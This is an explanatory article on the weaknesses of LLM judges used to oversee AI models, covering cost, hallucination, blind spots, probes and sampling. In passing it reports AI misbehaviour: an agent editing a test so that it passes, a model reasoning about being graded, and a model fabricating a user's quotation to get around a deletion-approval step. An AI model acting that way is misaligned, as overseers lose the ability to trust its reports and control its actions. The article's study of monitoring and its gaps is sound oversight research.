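# Weaknesses of LLM judges as oversight: cost, hallucination and blindness to behaviour nobody listed

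## How an LLM judge is used to oversee a model

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade, compare or flag a model's output. Developers usually give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with a weight on each. The judge may review anything from a single chat answer to a transcript, the full record of a model's run, which contains its messages, any visible reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Developers use judges to train language models, test them before release and monitor them in use.

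Researchers use LLM judges mainly because even a fairly small project can produce more text than they can read. For *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a board game. The training cost about $30,000 and produced 6,400 transcripts of roughly 50,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 320 million tokens in total. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

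Human readers are also expensive. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe the usual compromise, in which people label a small set of outputs and a judge labels a much larger one cheaply but with errors. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that commonly cited papers on LLM judges repeatedly assume, among other things, that judges are scalable and cheap. They argue that researchers adopted judges before properly checking these assumptions.

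### A single judgement

Overseeing a model with an LLM judge starts with writing the criteria. Sometimes experts write them, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. When a project needs thousands of rubrics, a language model often writes them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

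A program then sends the judge the task, the transcript and one criterion, and asks whether the transcript meets it. The judge can write out a reason, and it ends with a verdict, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no. The program repeats this for every criterion and combines the verdicts. The common way to combine them is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the verdict on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. Gunjal and colleagues divide S by the sum of the weights, which puts the result between 0 and 1 and makes scores from rubrics of different lengths comparable.

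Suppose a coding agent (a model that works on software by running commands) has to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The developer writes three criteria and uses the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave to Essential, Important and Optional items.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Judge's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The failing test now passes | 1.0 | 1 | The last test run shows no failures |
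| The closing message describes the changes accurately | 0.7 | 0 | The message mentions one changed file; the agent changed two |
| The new code follows the project's style | 0.3 | 1 | Naming and layout match the neighbouring files |

The sum is 1.0 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.3. Dividing by the total weight of 2.0 gives a score of 0.65.

The score holds less information than the verdicts. An agent that fixes the bug but fails the other two criteria gets 1.0 before division. So does an agent that leaves the bug in place, reports this honestly and writes tidy code, because 0.7 + 0.3 is also 1.0. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticises summed points in general because they can give different patterns of verdicts the same reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds that counting yes-or-no verdicts produces many ties. Ties matter in training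 because GRPO, a widely used method, compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group scores 0.65, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

Papers differ in how they score criteria that describe bad behaviour. Suppose the developer adds a fourth criterion, "the agent edited the test itself", with a weight of −0.9, and the judge finds that the agent did so. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds up the weights of all the criteria that hold, including negative ones, and then normalises the sum. Dividing by the total of the positive weights gives (1.3 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.20. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for avoiding the bad behaviour and divides by the total of the absolute weights, so the same verdicts give 1.3 / 2.9, or about 0.45. A reader who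 saw only the 0.45 could not tell that the agent had edited the test. For safety training, *RUBAS* (2026) therefore marks some criteria as non-negotiable, and violating one brings a penalty on the whole group of criteria it belongs to.

A cheaper method is to have the judge read the entire rubric at once and return a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods and got their best results overall from the single rating, on a scale of 1 to 10. The fixed weighted sum was easier to interpret but, in their words, "can be brittle". *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses single ratings for the whole rubric, but takes them from two judges and gives more weight to the more confident one. Other judges pick the better of two answers, but the order of the answers can bias their choice. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) avoids this by having the judge score each answer alone.

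### Where developers put judges to work

Four uses recur, and they differ mostly in what happens to the verdict afterwards.

In training, the judge's score serves as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from the model they were training, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score them, and adjusted the model towards the higher-scoring answers. The model trained with their best variant scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's direct ratings without a rubric. If the judge gives one verdict per criterion, scoring 16 answers on 7 to 20 criteria takes 112 to 320 verdicts per question. The training program uses only the score, so no person needs to read the verdicts.

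Evaluation before release covers fewer transcripts but checks each one for more behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions per model, in which an investigator model tests the model in simulated scenarios. A separate judge model scores the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, such as sycophancy or bypassing a human approval step. It applies nearly every dimension to every transcript, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Even three dozen dimensions would mean nearly 150,000 scores for each model, whereas Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. The company warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

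Monitoring runs on transcripts from training or real use, and the verdict is usually a flag. The rubric may be a single line. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about being graded by giving Claude Opus 4.8 a description of that behaviour and the full transcript, and asking for a yes or no. It told the judge to disregard cases in which the prompt itself had mentioned the grading. Anthropic also runs automated monitoring on its internal traffic, and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions there. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user.

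Summarising logs is the least structured of the four uses, since the judge returns prose instead of a verdict. Yan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash cut each transcript from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condense each group of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, read 50 of these condensed summaries with a rubric and proposed hypotheses about how the trained model's behaviour had changed. The 50 summaries reduced some 90 million tokens of transcript to about half a million, and Claude Opus 4.5 received none of the original text.

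### The three objections

The three objections concern this last use. In a February 2026 post announcing their paper, Yan, Yu and their co-authors named log summaries and rubric-based judges as the common ways of coping with output that people cannot read in full. They objected that both are expensive, prone to hallucination, and limited to "a small set of features you already know how to look for".

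The cost of an LLM judge comes from the number of calls to it. A developer who wants a separate verdict on each criterion pays for one call per criterion for every transcript, and the judge may have to process a long transcript again on each call. Yazdani and colleagues treat this cost as a separate problem because a longer rubric needs more judge requests.

A judge can hallucinate when it reads the transcript and writes its reasons. A hallucination here is a claim in the verdict, reasons or summary that the material does not support. In the coding example, the judge might write that the closing message mentions both changed files when it mentions only one, which would change the 0 in the second row to a 1. Someone who opened the transcript could catch that mistake. It is harder to catch in a chain of summaries, because the next model receives the false claim along with the true ones and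 cannot look anything up.

Of the three weaknesses, blindness enters first, when the criteria are chosen. Suppose the coding agent also switched off the project's error logging while making the repair. None of the three criteria mentions logging, so a judge that reads perfectly and follows its instructions still returns 0.65. This is unlisted behaviour, meaning behaviour that matters but that no criterion in the rubric names. A better judge model does not help if it scores only the listed criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces some of these gaps to rubrics written from a single point of view.

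None of this requires a model that is trying to fool its judge. All three weaknesses can appear with honest transcripts and well-meaning developers.

The post asserts the three objections but gives no price for judging the transcripts, no rate of hallucination and no count of behaviours that a rubric missed. The experiment behind it, on the strategy game Diplomacy, mostly tested whether hypotheses from different methods were useful, which is a related but separate question.

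The objections also differ in how much evidence they need. Simple arithmetic shows that cost grows with the number of calls, but whether the total is too high depends on prices and on how much harm a missed problem would do. How often judges hallucinate has to be measured, and probably varies with the judge and the length of the transcript. The objection that judges find only known features is close to true by definition for a judge that answers one narrow question at a time, but it goes too far as a claim about all LLM judges. Anthropic's audit includes a catch-all dimension for many forms of concerning behaviour, and Yan and colleagues themselves told their summarising model to emphasise anomalous behaviours without listing in advance everything that might count as one. Such broad instructions ask for more than a fixed list, though whether they work well is a separate question.

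### Measuring a judge's errors

Measuring a judge that flags transcripts requires four quantities. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain the bad behaviour. Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the judge flags, and the bad transcripts it doesn't flag are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct.

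Published work uses several names for these measures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM monitors, reports a miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. Shen and colleagues use "true positive rate" for recall and "false positive rate" for the false alarm rate.

Precision follows from the other three. With base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A judge's precision depends heavily on the base rate b, the share of transcripts that are bad. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts are bad, so b is 0.01%. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the bad transcripts and 9,999 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, and a person checking the flags would open roughly 111 harmless transcripts for every bad one. If one transcript in ten were bad, the same judge would have a precision of about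 91%.

A raw count of flags is a poor estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. In the same example, the judge flags about 1% of all transcripts, a hundred times the true rate. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using a small set of human labels and the large set of judge labels to estimate the base rate and the judge's two error rates together.

Developers can design a judge to flag only clear-cut cases. Anthropic did this with its classifier for detecting models that lie about their own work, which is "deliberately high precision". This reduces false flags but probably misses more ambiguous cases, so the 0.18% of training episodes it flagged for Mythos 5.1 on one shared set of environments may well be an undercount.

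The precision a judge needs depends on how much harm a false flag does. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates the precision needed for a monitor that interrupts a model mid-reasoning. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, between 56% and 59% of the flags have to be right before the interruptions do more good than harm, because interrupting sound reasoning often spoils it. In a more favourable case, more than 70% of the flags could be wrong and the monitor would still improve accuracy. When the flags go to people instead, each false one takes up reading time, and 10,000 false flags per million transcripts would bring back much of the reading the judge was meant to save.

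## What it costs to judge every transcript

Most of the cost of judging comes from a single multiplication. Let N be the number of transcripts, L their average length in tokens, P the price of an input token, K the number of separate calls per transcript and V the number of votes on each verdict. The judge's reading then costs

C = N × L × P × K × V

K is 1 if the judge reads the whole rubric at once, and equals the number of criteria if each gets its own call. Because a judge can return different verdicts on the same transcript, a developer may ask the same question several times and take the majority answer, which raises V above 1. The judge's output adds to the cost, at a higher price per token than input. The rubric also counts as input, but its few hundred tokens add little next to a long transcript.

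The model under review largely determines N and L. The developer chooses K and V, and also P through the choice of judge.

### One corpus, three designs

Yan and colleagues collected 6,400 Diplomacy transcripts, about 320 million tokens in all. Suppose an LLM judges them at illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The rubric has 20 criteria, and the judge writes 200 tokens for each verdict.

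| Design | Readings of each transcript | Reading cost | Reading cost with caching | Writing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call for the whole rubric | 1 | $640 | $640 | $256 |
| One call per criterion | 20 | $12,800 | $1,856 | $256 |
| One call per criterion, three votes each | 60 | $38,400 | $4,416 | $768 |

Judging would cost more than the $30,000 spent on training if it used a separate call for each rubric item, three votes and no caching. Using one call for the whole rubric would reduce the cost to about 3% of that sum. At 60 readings per transcript, the input tokens alone would cost more than training once their price passes about $1.56 per million.

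Judging is expensive with some designs and not with others, even when the judge, rubric and transcripts are the same. The expensive designs don't always give better results, as Gunjal and colleagues found with their single ratings. However, they were grading answers to individual questions. On a 50,000-token transcript, a judge answering twenty questions at once may well overlook more than one answering them separately.

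The caching column assumes that repeated input tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. With prompt caching, the provider stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt starts with the same text. The transcript therefore has to come before the criterion. If the criterion comes first, the prompts differ from the start and the provider has to process all 50,000 tokens again. The stored computation also expires, so the calls have to run close together.

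Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which can become the larger part of the bill. If the judge reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict instead of writing 200, the output cost of the 60-call design rises from $768 to $7,680, well above the $4,416 for cached reading. A developer can't always predict how many tokens the judge will write. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set a minimum of 128 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the model often produced many more.

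Summaries also use many output tokens. At the example prices, summarising a Diplomacy transcript in 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents for input and 10 cents for output, or $1,280 for the whole corpus, excluding the cost of summarising the summaries.

Falling token prices reduce all of these costs only if the other terms in the formula stay the same, and transcripts can grow faster than prices fall. Kramár and colleagues tested monitors on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, about 18 times the length of a Diplomacy transcript. Reading such a prompt once costs $1.80 at the example price. The price per token would have to fall 18-fold to bring that down to the 10 cents it costs to read a Diplomacy transcript.

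List price can also be a poor guide to the cost of a finished judgement. If one judge is half the price of another per output token but writes three times as many tokens, its output costs 50% more. Developers may also want a stronger judge as the model under review improves, in which case the price of the best current judge matters more than that of an older one.

### Reading a sample

A developer can also reduce N by judging a random sample. The saving is exactly proportional, and for common behaviour the sample loses little. Rare behaviour is a different matter. If a share p of all transcripts contains the behaviour, a random sample of n transcripts contains no example of it with probability

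(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of transcripts, a random sample of n transcripts misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. A developer needs to sample roughly 3/p transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The costs below assume the judge reads each transcript once, at 10 cents per transcript, and exclude the cost of the judge's output.

| How common the behaviour is | Chance that 1,000 transcripts contain none | Transcripts for a 95% chance of one example | Reading cost |
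| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | $30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | $300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | $30,000 |

Rates this low do occur in practice. The workarounds that Anthropic found in Fable 5.1's internal traffic were rarer than 1 in 10,000. Even the full Diplomacy corpus of 6,400 transcripts would be too small for behaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. It would contain no example about 53% of the time, and having the judge reread it would not help.

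These figures also depend on the judge catching every instance. If its recall is r, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − rp)ⁿ, so at 60% recall the developer needs about 50,000 transcripts instead of 30,000. If it also has a 1% false alarm rate, it would raise about 500 false flags on those 50,000 transcripts, along with about three correct ones.

Measuring how often the behaviour occurs takes more transcripts than finding it once. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 20% of that rate, a developer needs around 25 examples, which means collecting about 250,000 transcripts. Judging each one once would cost $25,000.

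The formula also assumes that the developer draws transcripts independently, but real samples often come in clusters. For their main sample, Yan and colleagues chose six of the eight groups in each training batch, then six of the sixteen transcripts in each chosen group, which gave 36 of the batch's 128 transcripts. Suppose ten transcripts in the corpus contain some odd behaviour. If they are scattered across different batches, this sample misses all ten about 4% of the time. If all ten are in one group, it misses them about 25% of the time, because two of every eight groups go unread. Transcripts in the same group start from the same conditions, so odd behaviour could plausibly cluster this way.

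A developer can learn from a good sample of transcripts whether a new model ever deletes files without permission. Sampling won't let the developer stop every deletion, though, because a monitor that reads 1% of transcripts will catch at most about 1% of the incidents.

### Costs that researchers have reported

Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026), in *DTScribe*, measured how much time a judge adds to a document-processing system. Their program reads papers about digital twins (computer models that mirror a physical system) and extracts up to 21 characteristics of each one. In one configuration, a large judge model checked the extracted text and sent weak items back for up to two more attempts. Extraction time rose from 62.5 to 647.9 seconds, and total run time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds. Accuracy improved by a relative 2.11% on average.

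The judge loop raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.7% to 94.7% on one paper, but on another its accuracy slipped from 84.6% to 84.0%. Fiter and colleagues advise against using a judge for this extraction task. They caution that their timings are relative estimates, because they ran many experiments in parallel on a hosted service. The extra time includes repeated extraction as well as judging, so a monitor that only returns a flag would add less time.

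A different kind of check worked better in the same system. After extraction, the program had to write a formal model of the digital twin, and a logical reasoner (ordinary software with no language model) tested the result for syntax errors and contradictions. With up to four rounds of repair, the share of valid outputs from a 20-billion-parameter model rose by about 40 percentage points on average. Ordinary software can't grade honesty or tact, but it can replace the judge on mechanical rubric criteria, such as whether a failing test now passes.

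The number of judgements grows fastest during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, to correct or withdraw its own false claims. Each training step used 32,768 attempted corrections, all of which needed grading. They estimated that grading the first 300 steps using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would cost about $344,064.

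That comes to 3.5 cents for each of about 9.8 million attempts. This seems low for checking a factual claim on the web, and the total is high only because training uses so many grades. Prasad and colleagues never paid this total. They computed rewards with probes instead, for about $3,818.

### Sending only the hard cases to an expensive judge

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Since the monitored model computes these anyway, the only extra computation is running the probe. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues say that using a second language model of similar ability to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service.

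Researchers built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into its public Gemini products. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model to classify the same input. The probe they selected did slightly worse than the language models on their combined error measure, scoring 2.64% against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

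The combined measure hides some larger differences between the probe and Flash. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense when almost all users are harmless. The probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. For attacks inside very long prompts, the probe missed 3% and Flash 6%. A developer who cares most about misses could reasonably prefer Flash in the first setting and the probe in the second.

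Probes and judges can also work together in a cascade, where a cheap monitor looks at everything and an expensive one sees only the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe's score two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the system treats the input as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it flags the input.
- Between the two, it asks the language model.

If the cheap monitor costs *a* per transcript, the expensive one costs *b*, and the cheap monitor passes on a share *d* of transcripts to the expensive one, the average cost per transcript is *a* + *db*. One cascade, with a probe as the cheap monitor and the language model Flash as the expensive one, had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At another setting, the cascade sent 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so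 the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash was overruling the probe on inputs that the probe handled better.

The cheap monitor can be a small language model instead of a probe. Suppose a small judge costs $0.20 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price in the Diplomacy example, and passes 10% of transcripts to the large judge. Running the small judge on every transcript costs $64, and running the large judge on the 10% costs another $64. The total is $128, compared with $640 for running the large judge on everything.

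In a cascade, a bad transcript that the small judge confidently clears never reaches the large one. Small models can be weak on the long inputs where a cascade's savings matter most. In the Gemini tests, the cheaper Flash Lite model missed 55% of the attacks in very long prompts. If most of those misses were made with high confidence, a cascade that started with Flash Lite would miss about half of these attacks, however good the second judge was.

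Probes had the same trouble with length until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a short request barely changes the average. The probe they selected instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. Another fix was to train a probe directly on long prompts, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

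### What the cheap monitors need first

Prasad and colleagues' $3,818 is about a ninetieth of the estimate for Gemini, but it covers only computing rewards during those 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues first had to train the probes on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled, and they collected about 659,000 graded attempts for the two probes that grade corrections and retractions. At the same 3.5 cents each, those labels would cost about $23,000, six times as much as running the probes. With the labels included, the total would be about a thirteenth of the Gemini estimate.

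That is still a large saving, and a developer who trains again for the same purpose could reuse the labels. But the figure excludes the labels for about 5 million factual claims that Gemini also checked so that other probes could learn to find false ones.

The probes for finding false claims imitated a judge, Gemini, but at test time they caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims it identified. Between 85% and 88% of their flags were right. That recall may be enough for training, where a model can learn from the errors that a probe does catch. A monitor meant to stop every serious incident would need much higher recall.

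Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with a judge built on the same model, Gemma. They had Gemma produce 256 attempted corrections for each flagged claim, then chose one using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. So Gemma's activations held information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its written ratings, and a developer who wants better verdicts from a small model may not need to pay for a larger one.

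These savings apply to a target that somebody has already named. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled attack requests for Kramár and colleagues, and Prasad and colleagues had their millions of checked claims. A developer can give a judge a new target by adding a sentence to the prompt, but a probe needs a new set of labelled examples, which is hard to assemble for behaviour that nobody has noticed yet. To use a probe, the developer also needs access to the model's activations, and many models available through a paid interface return only text.

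### The comparison with human readers

Even the expensive LLM judge designs still cost far less than human readers. At an assumed, fairly modest wage of $30 an hour, the 16,000 hours needed to read the Diplomacy corpus would cost $480,000. That is about 12 times the cost of the 60-call design without caching, and more than 500 times the cost of the design that covers the whole rubric in a single call. Experts in medicine or security would cost several times more.

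The reply is right about the price of reading everything, but few developers would pay people to do that. If judging costs too much, they will probably read a sample, use a probe or leave most transcripts unread, so a judge has to be worth its price compared with those options.

Having people check the judge's flags also adds to the cost. A Diplomacy transcript takes about two and a half hours to read. Suppose every transcript is harmless and the judge has a 1% false alarm rate on each of 20 criteria, with independent errors. About 18% of transcripts, or 1,165 out of 6,400, would then get at least one false flag. Reading those transcripts in full would take about 2,900 hours and cost $87,000, more than twice as much as the most expensive judging design in the table.

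Repeated votes could save more in reading costs than they add in judging costs. If errors on repeated votes were also independent, a majority of three would cut the false alarm rate on each criterion from 1% to about 0.03%, leaving around 38 falsely flagged transcripts. The extra votes would cost about $26,000 without caching and save more than $80,000 of reading. In practice, a judge will often repeat its mistake on the same transcript, so the saving would be smaller.

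A cheaper way to reduce the reading time is to have the judge quote the passage behind each flag. If a person can check a passage in ten minutes, reviewing the 1,165 flagged transcripts takes about 190 hours instead of 2,900 and costs roughly $5,800. This works only if the quoted passage exists in the transcript and the judge describes it correctly.

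## Judge hallucination: its kinds, its measured rates and the checks against it

A judge that flags behaviour for a person to check can quote a passage that isn't in the transcript, misread a real passage it quotes, or fail to report something serious. Researchers have at times called most of these errors hallucination, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which error it counts. The table separates four errors, using the example of the coding agent that had to repair a failing test.

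| Error | Example | What researchers measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | The judge reports that the agent edited the test, which the agent never touched | Share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags |
| Miss | The agent edited the test and the judge reports nothing | Share of bad transcripts that the judge passes |
| False reason | The judge rightly marks the closing message as inaccurate, but says it names a file that it doesn't name | Whether the reasons match the transcript, or change when nothing relevant has changed |
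| Undetected fabrication | The agent's code relies on a software package that doesn't exist, and the judge accepts it | Share of fabrications that the judge accepts |

Only false alarms and false reasons are judge hallucinations in the strict sense. A miss often means the judge overlooked something, and when a fabrication goes undetected, the agent made it up, not the judge.

Accepting a fabrication is also a kind of miss, but it needs a different remedy. A judge can catch an edited test by reading more carefully, because the edit is in the transcript, but it can't discover that way that a package doesn't exist. Researchers have measured these errors separately, with different judges and on different material, so there is no single hallucination rate for LLM judges.

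### Misses and false alarms on labelled examples

*AutoMonitor-Bench* has the widest comparison of misses and false alarms. It contains 1,505 pairs of one bad and one acceptable answer. The pairs cover three kinds of bad behaviour: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias (such as dropping a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one), and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored).

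Twenty-two language models acting as monitors had miss rates from under 10% to about 70%, and those that missed fewer bad answers tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked only for a yes or no, missed 15% of the bad answers and flagged 36% of the acceptable ones. It missed 6% of the safety violations but 24% of the sycophancy cases.

A false alarm rate of 36% would make a monitor close to useless on ordinary traffic, but the figure may make judges look somewhat worse than they are. For some questions, the researchers took two replies to a harmful request and counted the one that human raters had preferred as acceptable. The better of two replies isn't always good, so the judge may have been right to flag a few of the preferred ones. The prompt also asked broadly for a "safety and integrity audit" without naming a particular behaviour, and a judge with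 a specific criterion might do better.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, report much lower error rates from a more favourable setting. They gave 17 models impossible coding tasks, such as using a package that doesn't exist, mixed with similar tasks that were possible. Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted the 6,137 responses into hallucinations, refusals and correct answers.

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand. The judge caught 42 of the 45 hallucinations (93% recall) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 responses (a 5.4% false alarm rate), so 42 of its 47 flags (89%) were right. These figures don't measure whether the judge's reasons were sound.

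The judge was given a note explaining why each impossible request was impossible, so it only had to check whether the model had gone along with the request. The people labelling the responses also reviewed every disagreement after seeing the judge's verdict, which may have biased their labels towards it. However, the five false alarms may not all be misreadings. Most disagreements were over answers that used a real package but invented one of its functions, which people could reasonably call either a hallucination or an ordinary bug.

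The sample is also small. With 45 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 82% to 98%. The interval for the false alarm rate is about 2% to 12%, and that uncertainty matters a great deal when bad transcripts are rare.

Smaller judges without an answer key did far worse. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had three large models plant small errors in real code, each a plausible but invented method, parameter, variable or import. Three small OpenAI models then judged whether the planted code was correct, given the lines around it. Of the 99,920 errors that all three judged, the average judge accepted about 78% as correct, and 57% were accepted by all three.

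The researchers made the errors hard to spot by telling the generating models to keep the invented names plausible and give no hint that anything was wrong. But they selected errors to balance the set by language, error type and source repository, not because judges had missed them. They used the judges' verdicts only in a later experiment on how difficulty affects training. The 78% rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for these small judges on plausible one-line errors, and probably much too high for cruder mistakes.

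Erfanian and colleagues report no false alarm rate, so we can't tell from their figure whether a judge was careless or approved nearly everything. The judges also failed partly because they lacked information. They saw a single file and couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar method was defined elsewhere in the project. They accepted 93% of the invented imports, compared with about 75% of each of the other kinds, and even a careful reading of a file can't show whether an imported package exists.

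Dasu and colleagues' judge missed 7% of fabrications, while these judges missed 78%. The judges, errors and prompts all differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the answer key, though the key is a plausible main cause. An overseer reading an agent's transcript is usually closer to the position of the judges without a key, because nobody has written down what the agent got wrong.

### Five judges without expert labels

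Often there are no labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, to coach dental hygiene students and had each respond to the same 200 scenarios. Five judges then decided whether each answer contained an invented or unsupported claim. Depending on the judge, the share of answers flagged ranged from 4.5% to 39% for Qwen3-8B and from 3.5% to 21.5% for Granite-4.1-8B.

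Without expert labels, these flag rates can't be split into correct flags and false alarms, but they set a minimum on the errors. GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged the most, and Granite-4.2-30B, which flagged the least, gave opposite verdicts on about 29% of the 400 answers. If each answer either did or didn't contain an invented claim, one of the two judges was wrong every time they disagreed. At least one judge must therefore have been wrong on at least half of those answers, or nearly 15% of the total. Some of the disagreement may come from the criterion, since "unsupported" can be read strictly or leniently.

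DeShong and colleagues also counted how often at least one other judge confirmed a flag. The share was 68% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96% for Gemma-4-31B, with the other three in between. Judges that flag few answers tend to score higher on this measure, so GPT-6.1 Sol's low share is weak evidence that it invents hallucinations. It flagged 121 answers, so it could confirm many of the other judges' flags but not its own. If all five had flagged answers at random at their own rates, the others would still have confirmed about 55% of Gemma's flags and 44% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

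GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge raised. They could be false alarms or inventions that the other four judges missed. The researchers leave the question to future expert review, which is right because outvoting a judge doesn't show that it was wrong.

Developers can check a judge without experts by looking at how it scores plainly broken output. Across the Qwen3-8B models trained on different amounts of data, 35 answers ran into the length limit, nearly all after trailing off into repeated, unrelated or made-up text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 18 of these as containing hallucinations, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged 2. Some of Granite-4.2-30B's passes may be defensible, because repetition isn't fabrication. But it also gave the broken answers an average relevance score of 0.98 out of 1, almost the same as for complete answers, so it isn't ready to monitor anything.

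### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A judge's reasons matter even when its verdict is right, because people act on them. A developer who reads that the agent misreported a file will look at that file.

Dasu and colleagues found a judge reporting refusals that hadn't happened. In 33 of their responses, the model had used its whole output budget on reasoning and returned no answer. When the judge was given an empty answer beside a note saying that the task was impossible, it often recorded a refusal. The researchers fixed this with a simple rule in code that labels such responses before they reach the judge.

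Their judge was right 94% of the time about whether a response was a hallucination, but it was less reliable at describing the hallucinations it found. For the 42 responses that both it and the human labels counted as hallucinations, the two agreed only 67% of the time on how the model had behaved. The options were that the model had fabricated confidently, voiced doubts and gone ahead anyway, quietly solved a different task, or returned something degenerate. The boundaries between these are blurry, so not every disagreement means the judge's description was false.

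Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test whether a judge's reasons depend on the text at all. Each judge compares two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from older extractive software, which copies sentences from the source. The judge picks the better summary and explains its choice. The researchers change the labels on the summaries but not the texts. The judge sees either no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, an authoritative-looking badge that carries no information, or the swapped labels followed by the true ones.

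If the reasons rest on the text, they should stay roughly the same. The most telling cases are those in which the judge reaches the same verdict with swapped labels as with none. For these, the researchers turn both explanations into vectors that represent their meaning and compute

δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

This measure is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. A separate measure records whether the new explanation has moved towards the language the label suggests. Tapwal and colleagues found that swapped labels and meaningless badges substantially affected the judges' verdicts and explanations.

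The method measures how unstable the reasons are, not how often they're false, since two differently worded explanations can both be true. But if a judge reaches the same verdict on a summary with and without its label, and credits the summary with qualities the label suggests when the label is shown, the explanation probably doesn't reflect how the judge decided. A developer could run the same test on a monitor by showing it the same transcript twice, each time under a different model's name.

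A judge can also get its facts right and still give a useless verdict because of the question it was asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests had been denied by a set of rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified them. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That was true, but if the family brought their assets under the limit and reapplied, they would be denied again.

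The study covers 141,750 explanations from 20 models. For each one, a program could work out from the rules whether acting on it could succeed. When LLM judges graded whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation and did little better than chance at separating the useful ones from the useless ones. A strong judge did separate them when it graded whether acting on the explanation would work.

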